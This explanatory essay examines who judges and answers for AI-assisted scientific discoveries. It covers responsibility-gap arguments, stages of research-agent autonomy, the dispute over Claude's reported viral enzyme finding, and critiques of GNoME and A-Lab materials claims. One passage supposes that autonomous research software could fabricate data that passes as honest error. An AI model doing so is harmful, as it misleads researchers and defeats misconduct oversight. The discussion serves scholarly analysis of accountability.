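# Human judgement and responsibility in discoveries made with AI

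## The claim that AI shows and people decide

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search datasets too large for anyone to read, predict the structures of molecules, propose hypotheses and, increasingly, carry out long stretches of a project with little supervision. *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* (Noble, 2026) describes the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, both awarded for work on AI, as a "coming of age" for these tools. When AI does part of the work behind a discovery, someone has to settle who judges the result, who decides what to do with it and who is responsible if it is wrong.

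Many scientists and institutions make much the same claim, that AI widens what researchers can observe while decisions about using the findings stay with people. The Royal Society's *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers the British science academy's own use of AI, includes the principle that "People, not systems, remain responsible for our most critical scientific judgement and decisions." Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford and a vice president of the Society, writes that AI may help with the doing but that "the thinking in science and AI needs to remain the responsibility of the human". Lotz and Wenzel (2026), working researchers at a German institute for digital medicine, write in *Research with AI Agents* that AI is a tool and that people remain the responsible authors, who "decide what to delegate and how to review the results".

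These statements differ more than they seem to. Lotz and Wenzel describe what people do, while Noble says what people should keep doing. The Royal Society refers only to the "most critical" judgements and doesn't say who makes the rest. Bashir Al-Hashimi and Nick Jennings, two British university leaders who defended the claim in Times Higher Education in 2026, thought the main risk was that humans disengage. If humans can disengage, the claim is at least partly an instruction that scientists can fail to follow.

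### The argument from instruments

The best case for the claim runs roughly as follows.

1. Instruments such as the microscope extended what people could observe and left the decisions about those observations to people.
2. AI is an instrument of this kind.
3. Only people can hold duties and deserve blame.
4. So people keep both the decisions and the responsibility for them.

The microscope supports step 1, though less neatly than the argument suggests. In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we should believe in things that we can see only through a lens. His answer depends on what microscopists do with their hands. A beginner cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he has started dissecting flies under the lens. A biologist becomes surer that part of a cell is where the image shows it when she pushes a tiny glass needle into it and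 watches the fluid ooze out. Microscopists don't need the optical theory required to build the instrument, and hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Hacking supposed that nobody understood how the microscope works until the physicist Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873, some two centuries after the first burst of discoveries.

People still made the decisions throughout, and they found them hard. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to have a microscope in his laboratory because he thought that each observer sees in his own way when viewing conditions are so poor. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were seriously debating whether certain globules, which in fact came from the instrument, belonged to living tissue.

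Step 2 draws mainly on the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys. His *Extending Ourselves* (2004) compares computer methods, which enlarge our power to model the world mathematically, with scientific instruments, which enlarge our access to the world itself. In a review of the book, Thagard found that the parallel also held in psychology and neuroscience. He added that instruments there sometimes contradict what people sincerely report about their own minds. For example, people who say they have no racial prejudice may show negative associations in reaction-time experiments. An instrument is still an instrument when its reading overrides a human observer's report, because somebody else weighs one against the other.

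Humphreys himself raised the main difficulty a few years later. Replying to two critics who had said that computer simulations raise few new philosophical problems, Humphreys (2008) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computation makes humans less central to how knowledge is gained. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that matters to whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if she could never know them all, given the kind of creature she is. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which he called the anthropocentric predicament. The International Science Council's *Types of AI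 and their use in science* (2025) similarly says that computational systems restructure human enquiry as well as enhance it.

Opacity alone probably does not invalidate the analogy. If Hacking is right, the microscope was opaque to everyone for two hundred years, and people learned from it anyway. Eventually its users could also use the needle to reach the object they saw. AI seems to be a good instrument where researchers have some equivalent, such as an experiment or an independent measurement, and a doubtful one where they have only its output. Unlike a microscope, many AI systems also do something close to picking the slide when they sort through a million candidates and return twenty.

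### Five decisions in one search

"Using" a finding covers at least five decisions: what to search for, what counts as a finding, what to believe, what to publish and what to apply. In an invented example, a lake ecologist has ten years of underwater recordings from a reservoir where, some summers, fish die in large numbers. She asks an AI system to search the recordings for sounds that come before a die-off.

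Several people have shaped what the search can find. The ecologist chose fish deaths over algae because the water company keeps counts of dead fish. An engineer put the microphones near the dam years ago. The software's developer set it to skip any sound shorter than half a second, and the ecologist may not know that. Real systems have similar limits. Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a system from Cologne whose language model formulated its own hypotheses about tissue samples and wrote the code to test them. The model could build them only from a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from an earlier processing step that relied on pathologists' annotations. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella argues more generally that human designers have to tell an AI model what the world is like through the data they choose for training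 and testing it.

The software returns 300 sounds in order of score, and the ecologist listens to the top twenty. One is a low clicking that came before nine of the eleven fish die-offs, but also occurred fourteen times when no fish died. Whether that counts as a finding depends on her threshold, which would be better set before she looked. The software has also made part of the decision by ranking the sounds, because she will never hear number 240.

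The ecologist still has to decide what to believe about the clicking, which was followed by deaths 9 times out of 23, or about 39% of the time. The clicks could be gas escaping from the mud as oxygen runs low. They could also come from a pump that the company runs in hot weather, in which case the heat kills the fish and the clicks only show that the pump is on. She can test this by asking the company to switch off the pump. How sure she needs to be depends partly on how serious a mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. Noble warns that the opacity of AI models makes it easier for researchers to accept a wrong conclusion, especially one that matches their hypothesis. An ecologist who always suspected low oxygen will tend to favour the gas explanation.

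Then she has to decide whether to publish on eleven events or wait another summer, and whether to name the reservoir if it holds a rare fish that poachers want. Reviewers and editors share in this decision.

The water company decides whether to apply the finding. Suppose that running its aerators for one alarm costs £2,000, that a die-off costs £50,000, and that aeration works. Running them for all 23 alarms would have cost £46,000 and prevented nine die-offs, which would have cost £450,000. The company could sensibly act on the clicking while the ecologist still doubts that it has anything to do with the mud. If aeration were more expensive or less reliable, the company could have good reason to do nothing even if she were certain of the mechanism.

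So no single fact settles whether people keep the decisions. In the example, people decide what to believe, publish and apply. What counts as a finding depends partly on their judgement and partly on a ranking that none of them wrote, and a developer who has never heard of the reservoir partly decided what to search for. The developer is also a person, but defenders of the claim usually mean the researcher using the AI.

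### What it takes to be responsible

Four terms are easily confused in this debate. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome because one had some control over it, a duty regarding it and the capacity for moral choice. Accountability means having to explain a result to others and, if it is wrong, correct it and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty for it. Oversight means that a person or body checks an AI system's work and has the power to stop or change it.

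Someone can easily be accountable, blameworthy or legally liable without being all three. If the ecologist's paper turns out to be wrong through bad luck alone, she is accountable for correcting it, but nobody need think worse of her. The company might be liable for dead fish under a law that does not require proof of fault. In *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research*, the report of a workshop of German physicists and astronomers, Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues (2025) try to keep the three together. They say that responsibility for using AI rests with the researcher or, in industry, with a designated person who can verify the algorithms, and that this person's reputation and legal liability are tied to it.

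Blame is the most demanding of these. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give three conditions for moral responsibility: the person caused the act, is a moral agent, and had a duty related to the act. Their example is a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but cannot yet make choices based on moral principles, so blame passes to the parent, who had a duty to supervise the child and helped cause the damage by not doing so. Philosophers commonly require knowledge and control as well, meaning that the person knew the relevant facts and could have used them to act differently.

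Resnik and colleagues argue that AI systems lack moral capacity. They hold that making a moral choice requires understanding one's duty and being internally motivated to act on it, and they see insufficient evidence that current systems do either. They compare AI to a fuel pump. When one fails, people fix or replace it, and it would be odd to resent it. They use the same reasoning to argue that journals should not name AI systems as authors. They admit that the matter is controversial, that some philosophers set a lower standard, and that future systems might meet even theirs. Step 3 looks fairly safe for present systems.

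This result also rules out only blaming the machine, and leaves open whether anyone else can be blamed. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, point out a problem for research misconduct rules, which separate honest error from wrongs that people commit knowingly, intentionally or recklessly. Software has no intentions in the relevant sense, so if it fabricates a data point, the fabrication could pass as an honest error.

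### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, named this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies in a manual how the machine will behave, and by doing so hands control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

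In another version of the example, the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to avoid ground that looks difficult. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. He thought such cases would become more common as programmers moved from writing each line of code to training networks whose contents they cannot read.

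Matthias's example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsied cells is closer to research. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, so a healthy person occasionally gets a frightening diagnosis. Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having a pathologist confirm every result, because the designers built the system for places that have no pathologist. If every machine came with an expert to check it, he argues, nobody would need the machine. He thinks supervision is impossible wherever a machine has information that its operator lacks, or works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap in responsibility.

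Lotz and Wenzel reach the same problem from a different starting point. They think people should read critically everything an AI agent produces, but concede that this is hardly feasible. They also hold that only people who are able to check the work can bear responsibility for it. Together, these views imply that nobody can bear responsibility for much AI-assisted research, which cannot be what they want.

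One reply to Matthias is that the person who used the machine could not predict its behaviour, but she did control the choice to use it. The parent in the gift shop did not control the child's hand either. Matthias partly grants this reply in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers. On this view, a scientist who publishes an unchecked result can deserve blame for publishing it, even if she could not have foreseen the particular error.

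Research also allows time for checking, which the Mars vehicle did not. A false pattern in the reservoir recordings hurts no one until somebody publishes it or acts on it, and a person can decide not to do either. The responsibility gap therefore seems narrower in science than in Matthias's cases. It widens again where nobody can check the result, or where software acts without waiting for a person, as in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Even then, people can be accountable without being to blame. For example, a journal can demand a correction from an author who did nothing wrong.

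In the argument from instruments, the conclusion follows from step 3 only if people really have control and knowledge. People therefore remain responsible only where they still actually make the decisions.

### AI research agents and the stages of autonomy

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps, such as searching data or writing code, without a person directing each step. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald sort the use of AI in research by how much autonomy the system has, and Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock use the same scheme:

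| Stage | Role of AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | People do all the research |
| 1 | A tool without autonomy | People supervise and control the tool |
| 2 | An assistant with significant autonomy | People still supervise and control the assistant |
| 3 | An independent researcher that generates its own knowledge | No substantial supervision or control |

The argument from instruments fits stage 1 very well, but at stage 3 the claim that AI shows and people decide is false by definition. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock put today's research agents at stage 2 and add that some could probably work with nearly full autonomy, though with significant limitations, if people allowed it.

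Stage 2 covers very different divisions of labour. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of cooperating agents that proposes hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his collaborators asked it how certain mobile stretches of DNA could spread across bacterial species, and within two days it gave the answer that they had verified by experiment but not yet published. The researchers chose the question, and their experiments let them recognise the answer as correct. Google says that the system is meant to aid discovery, not automate it, which is roughly the claim that AI shows and people decide. Resnik and colleagues find this disingenuous from a company racing to automate intellectual labour.

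Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock open their paper with a scene in which a scientist assigns a project to her chief agent. Two weeks later the agent has directed other agents and robots, hired a few humans for jobs the robots could not do, analysed the data and drafted the article. She reads it, likes it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it. She set the project and approved the paper, but the agent seems to have made most of the decisions in between, including what counted as a finding. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock grant that a researcher may not know all the decisions an autonomous agent made, but they still want a human to take responsibility for the accuracy of the work. They propose involving people early and at the crucial decision points. That would preserve the claim that AI shows and people decide by changing how scientists work, but it does not show that the claim is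 true of how they work now.

Critics can object to the claim in three ways. The search already reflects choices about data, categories and cut-offs, so some decisions have been made before a researcher sees any result. People may also be unable to check what an AI system gives them, in which case their approval provides no real oversight. Finally, scientists may be the wrong people to decide, because a mistaken or dangerous finding often harms patients or a public that had no say in it.

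## An AI search of viral DNA and the dispute over who found the enzymes

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". A few days later, a biologist in Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had shared their unpublished work with Claude. If Anthropic's description is right, AI did much more than show people something, and people made fewer of the decisions than the usual claim allows. But people may have shown Claude more than that description suggests if the biologist is right.

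### Reverse transcriptases and jumbo phages

Cells copy DNA into RNA and use much of that RNA to make proteins. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of these enzymes to sense invading viruses, and some viruses use them against other viruses, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report on the dispute that The Irish Times carried.

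Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and jumbo phages have unusually long DNA. Researchers at UNC Charlotte say that only one of the largest kind, the megaphages, will grow in a laboratory. Biologists know the others from DNA collected in places such as the human gut.

Public databases hold enormous amounts of such DNA, and nobody knows what most of the genes in it do. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint behind the announcement, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary search software collects relatives of a known system and sorts them by features someone chose beforehand, so it misses other kinds of oddities. A biologist reading the DNA might spot them, but could not read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could. If they can, an AI search is less confined to its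 designers' categories than critics of the claim suppose.

### The search, step by step

Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems, and gave them five reverse transcriptases as examples. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech account, they also told the agents to use undescribed partner genes right beside the enzyme's own gene as a clue. This advice drew on the scientists' expert knowledge that reverse transcriptases in bacteria often work with a protein and an RNA encoded at the same spot. Their instructions did not mention repeated DNA.

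The agents then ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The preprint's figures, as reported in Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), are 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. (Elsewhere the company speaks of 20 candidates.)

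The pattern that made the news was found during a side investigation. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. This agent loaded the DNA as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Yoon and colleagues trace this behaviour to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps and compared the layout with known systems. It also searched the scientific literature for an earlier description before filing its report, as Goel (2026) recounts in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*.

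Anthropic's scientists took the finding into the laboratory, where people did all the experiments, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

### What nobody has shown yet

Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short repeat. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, an array of repeats produces short RNAs, which guide a protein to the DNA it should cut. The laboratory work showed that the ART array also produces distinct short RNAs. In published measurements from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function.

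Nobody knows what it does. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic defends the comparison by saying that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to test whether ART can edit genes, but so far nobody has seen it do so. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but said that they demonstrate neither gene editing nor a mechanism.

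Anthropic's claim is also narrower than the discovery of a new enzyme. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and the company says that Claude appears to be the first to notice the array and the additional protein. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported this distinction on the day.

### Testing "on its own"

Anthropic's scientists wrote that their AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". The main decisions were divided as follows.

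| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To look for reverse transcriptases, and in which database | Anthropic's scientists |
| Which five examples to give, and to treat partner genes as the clue | Anthropic's scientists |
| What software to write and which leads to follow | Agents |
| Which candidates deserved a report | Agents |
| To read the DNA beside one odd group of enzymes, and to treat its repeats as important | Agents |
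| Whether the system was new | Agents searched the literature; the scientists put their names to the answer |
| To test the array in the laboratory | Anthropic's scientists |
| What to claim in public, and when | Anthropic's scientists and executives |

The phrase is fair for the hours between the instructions and the reports, when the agents made most of the decisions about what counts as a finding. They scored 3,564 families and filed 19 reports, so the scientists who read the reports were choosing from only about one in 190 of the families. Gustavo Sudre, who works on genomics and AI at King's College London, thought this was a real shift from asking a model to analyse a dataset, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

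"On its own" is much harder to defend as a description of the whole discovery. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such experts know which family of enzymes is likely to be worth searching. Sudre's point still holds, because the agents picked out a feature that the experts had not asked for.

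How much the experts contributed depends on the wording of their instructions, but the Irish Times reports that they did not describe the precise prompts. Anthropic had been more open a month earlier. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets, with what the company called minimal human involvement. Anthropic published the data and the prompt, and listed what people had done during the runs, such as approving requests for network access. Even if nobody intervenes in a search, its prompt can contain a great deal of human expertise. Anthropic's prompt was about 30,000 tokens long, perhaps 20,000 words of advice on protein design.

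This search succeeded because one agent sent another to a particular stretch of DNA, and a second search with the same instructions could easily go another way. If each run had a one in ten chance of finding the array, ten further runs would all miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Even with a one in four chance per run, all ten would miss it about 6% of the time. A biologist whose search comes back empty has therefore learned rather little about whether there was anything to find, and she cannot learn from the reports what the agents passed over. She can run the search again, which takes 21 hours and a lot of computing, but she has to decide when to stop.

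### Mestre's account

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. He worked briefly as a consultant for ReNegade Therapeutics, which in 2023 filed a patent on reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found. The filing names him as a co-inventor. At Copenhagen he and his colleagues studied the systems further and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". They had not published their findings when Anthropic made its announcement.

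They had, however, been using Claude for about three years to write code, draft manuscripts and handle administrative work. Mestre says he gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper describing jumbotrons. In an interview with the Anadolu news agency, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he said that extensions also let Claude access parts of his research files on Google Drive and his Slack messages. New York Times reporters reviewed some of this material and found that Claude seemed to have been extensively involved in his research.

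Mestre says the overlap goes beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses. Anthropic considers the array and the associated protein Claude's key contribution, but Mestre says his group had identified both more than a year earlier. He was also struck that both groups had used the same dataset, from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA made during a jumbo phage infection. Anthropic's scientists say Claude independently retrieved the raw data and used it to show that the phage produces large amounts of ART's RNAs. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year before, for much the same purpose, and had told Claude about it.

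He does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately, and says he could not prove it. He says information from his group may have entered the model's training data, but he thinks it more plausible that much more prior knowledge and human direction went into the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

### Anthropic's reply and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the ART system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first claim is consistent with Mestre's account, because he had not published. The denial about training matters more, because a model does not change when a scientist lets it read a file during a conversation. For the file to influence someone else's later search, the company would ordinarily have to train a model on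 a record of that conversation. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, Mestre's chats did not influence the search in this way, but outsiders cannot confirm the statement.

The resemblance between the two findings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ART is a real feature of certain viruses and any two groups that find it will report the same genes. The shared dataset is slightly stronger evidence. But anyone checking whether a jumbo phage makes these RNAs would look for measurements taken during an infection, and few such datasets may exist. Mestre himself acknowledges that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things.

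According to Yoon and colleagues, transcripts of the agents' sessions show that Claude identified the family by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This counts against the idea that the agent simply recited an answer, but it doesn't explain why the supervising agent chose that stretch of DNA. A model can also use a fact from its training without the transcript showing where the fact came from. To guard against this problem in its protein project, the company included two new targets so that Claude could not rely on past successes in its training data or online.

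In principle, an outside auditor could get better evidence by searching the training data for Mestre's drafts, or just for the word "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase". Testing his preferred explanation would be even easier, since Anthropic would only have to publish the prompts and the five examples. In mid-October, Mestre still said that he could not tell whether his work had led Claude to the result. Anthropic's announcement, as modified on 28 October, still said that Claude had worked with only high-level direction.

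### Who has to look for earlier work

An agent searched the literature and found no earlier description, and according to Mestre none had been published. But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems and that he and others had been discussing them with Mestre for years. Someone who knew whom to ask might have learned this from a few phone calls, and software that searches published papers cannot replace that knowledge.

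Scientists do not normally owe one another a search for unpublished work, because such a search would be impossible to complete. How hard they should look depends on what they claim. Claiming that nobody has published a finding requires a search of papers and, in a field with commercial uses, of patent filings, while claiming that nobody has noticed it requires asking the people most likely to have done so. Anthropic made the second, stronger claim in its announcement, qualified by "appears", but only the first in its reply to Mestre. Others left out the qualification, as in PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026). If Mestre's account is right, at least one group had already noticed the enzymes.

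The people who sign the preprint are accountable for its claim of novelty and have a duty to check it, even if they gave the task to an agent. It is less clear whether they deserve blame, because an honest search can miss work that was kept secret. But now that they know of Mestre's work, they can describe it in the next version, and they would owe him that even if the two discoveries were entirely independent.

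### What a company owes its users

Scientists have long shown unpublished work to people who could profit from it. A peer reviewer reads a rival's manuscript months before anyone else, and by convention must not use it. Anthropic's position is partly similar, because it sells Claude to biologists and now runs its own biology laboratory. But a reviewer knows what he has read, while a company could in theory benefit from a customer's unpublished results without any employee seeing them, if the results went into training data.

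Anthropic says it keeps its biologists away from customers' conversations, but this deals with only part of the problem. The rest depends on what goes into training. Before users upload anything, they need an explanation that a busy doctoral student will understand, covering both what they type and the files and messages that the model reaches through extensions. When a user has dated drafts and a plausible complaint, the company should probably bear the burden of answering it, because it has the training data and the user doesn't. It could reasonably refuse to open that data to every claimant, since this might expose other customers' work, but using an independent auditor would avoid that problem.

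There is also a commercial reason to do this. Mestre said he had completely changed how he did science to use Claude, but after the announcement he began winding down his projects with it. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving such tools their unpublished results. A leading mathematician had recently raised a similar worry, after OpenAI researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing puzzle he had been working on with the company's AI.

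### The decision to announce

Anthropic, not an AI agent, decided to publish the finding. It released the preprint before peer review, as biologists often do, and on the same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the finding to the UN Security Council. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he called it "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. The headline in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, left out Amodei's uncertainty.

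Publishing the preprint early seems defensible. It let other laboratories start testing the system, and Anthropic invited them to help work out its function. It also revealed the overlap with Mestre's work within days. Amodei acknowledged that a group at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so Anthropic could have lost its claim to be first if it had waited.

The remark about gene editing carried more inductive risk and is harder to justify. A mistaken report of a repeat pattern wastes some time for a few biologists, while a mistaken hint of a new gene-editing mechanism can mislead investors and patients. The people who chose to include the hint also had a financial interest in it, because observers expected Anthropic to go public soon at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Anthropic could have published the array in September and said nothing about gene therapy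 until someone had shown that the enzyme works.

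## Predicted materials and the question of how much more AI shows

Anthropic's agents drew attention to one feature in the DNA of certain viruses, but other projects have produced far longer lists. The first half of the claim, that AI widens what researchers can observe, is easiest to test when researchers publish a count that others can check. Materials scientists published two such counts in November 2023, and other chemists soon examined both.

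### Two million crystals

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) to predict which crystals could exist. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that could power future technologies. They and their colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" in their Nature paper.

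Software proposes candidate materials, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates each candidate's energy and discards the unpromising ones. The team then calculates the energy of the remaining candidates with density functional theory, a slower method based on quantum mechanics. The network learns from those results before the next round. Its original training data came from the Materials Project, a database that took over a decade to develop, according to Berkeley Lab.

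A crystal counts as "stable" here if no mixture of other known compounds, with the same elements in the same proportions, has a lower energy. If a compound AB has an energy of −0.50 units per atom and the best alternative mixture has −0.45, AB is stable, because breaking it up would take energy. If someone then predicts another compound of A and B, and a mixture containing it has an energy of −0.52, AB is no longer stable, although AB itself has not changed. This is why DeepMind gives two numbers. The 2.2 million crystals are stable relative to the Materials Project, as Aykol (2024) specified in a talk for the company, but only about 380,000 remain stable once the new crystals are also compared with one another.

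The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero, whereas chemists usually make inorganic crystals in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. If two metals have atoms of similar size and charge, the atoms normally scatter at random over the same positions in the crystal. The calculation has to put one particular atom in each position, so it often describes an ordered arrangement that is unlikely to form in a furnace. A chemist also can't learn from the energy alone how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

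### What two chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, who had spent decades making new compounds, examined the predictions. They checked the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online archive for obvious problems, and picked ten entries at random from the list of stable crystals, which then held 384,870. They also compared the symmetries of all 384,870 with those of crystals that people have made.

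Spotting some of the problems took little knowledge of chemistry. The list had 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium, and the two groups together made up about 11% of the list. One compound in the archive combined terbium and samarium with so much fluorine that the crystal would hold loose fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does.

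The most common problem was false order. In one entry, terbium and samarium sit in separate positions, but their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix. The crystal would then have the same structure as a lanthanum compound that a chemist described in 1960. False order lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri could look for its effects across the whole list. The two most common symmetry types among known crystals account for about 16% of them, but just over 2% of DeepMind's. The ten random entries were further evidence of false order, because all had counterparts in the standard database of known crystal structures, usually with higher symmetry.

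Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, ten random picks would miss all of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), so the list could still contain tens of thousands of new structures. Cheetham and Seshadri thought it must include some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find one. They judged the underlying approach sound because it produced credible compositions, and called it impressive that the software could find new ones, such as a combination of gallium, niobium and osmium. They mainly objected to the word "materials". In their view, a compound becomes a material when someone shows that it is useful, and nobody had done that for any compound on the list.

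DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by all the claims in its Nature paper, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials independently. The paper had reported 736. This is good evidence that the method can identify crystals that really exist. It is weaker evidence that AI showed scientists materials they would not otherwise have found, because they made these crystals without GNoME. To show that, chemists would have to make a material because it was on GNoME's list, and then find that it was new.

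### A robot laboratory and its 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, was built for roughly this purpose. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. Software proposes recipes by analogy with published ones, and tries another if less than half of the product is the intended compound. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. People obtained two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. The team had chosen targets from the Materials Project, checked them against DeepMind's data and left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, so the A-Lab's success rate does not apply to DeepMind's whole list.

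The count depended on knowing what the robots had made. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. But different crystals can have almost identical patterns, and the patterns of a mixture overlap. The later version of the team's paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes how software dealt with this. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared its elements. They ran 100 variants of the network on each measured pattern and took the most frequent answer. Another program then adjusted a model of the sample to bring its calculated pattern closer to the measured one, a procedure called refinement. If the match was poor, people analysed the pattern by hand.

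Chemists at Princeton and University College London reviewed all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
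|---|---|
| The match was so poor that it proved nothing | 18 |
| The team analysed a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The identification was right, but others had already reported the compound | 3 |

An oxide of magnesium and nickel, one of the two compounds that people had finished by hand, shows how this happened. In the predicted crystal, the two metals take separate positions, which would produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. The measured pattern lacks them because the product was a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of material chemists have studied for years. The two oxides mix in any proportion, and as the share of nickel rises, the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) to 4.172. The A-Lab team's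 own file gave 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium.

Five other compounds were lead and antimony oxides whose disordered versions chemists had reported in the 1980s. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

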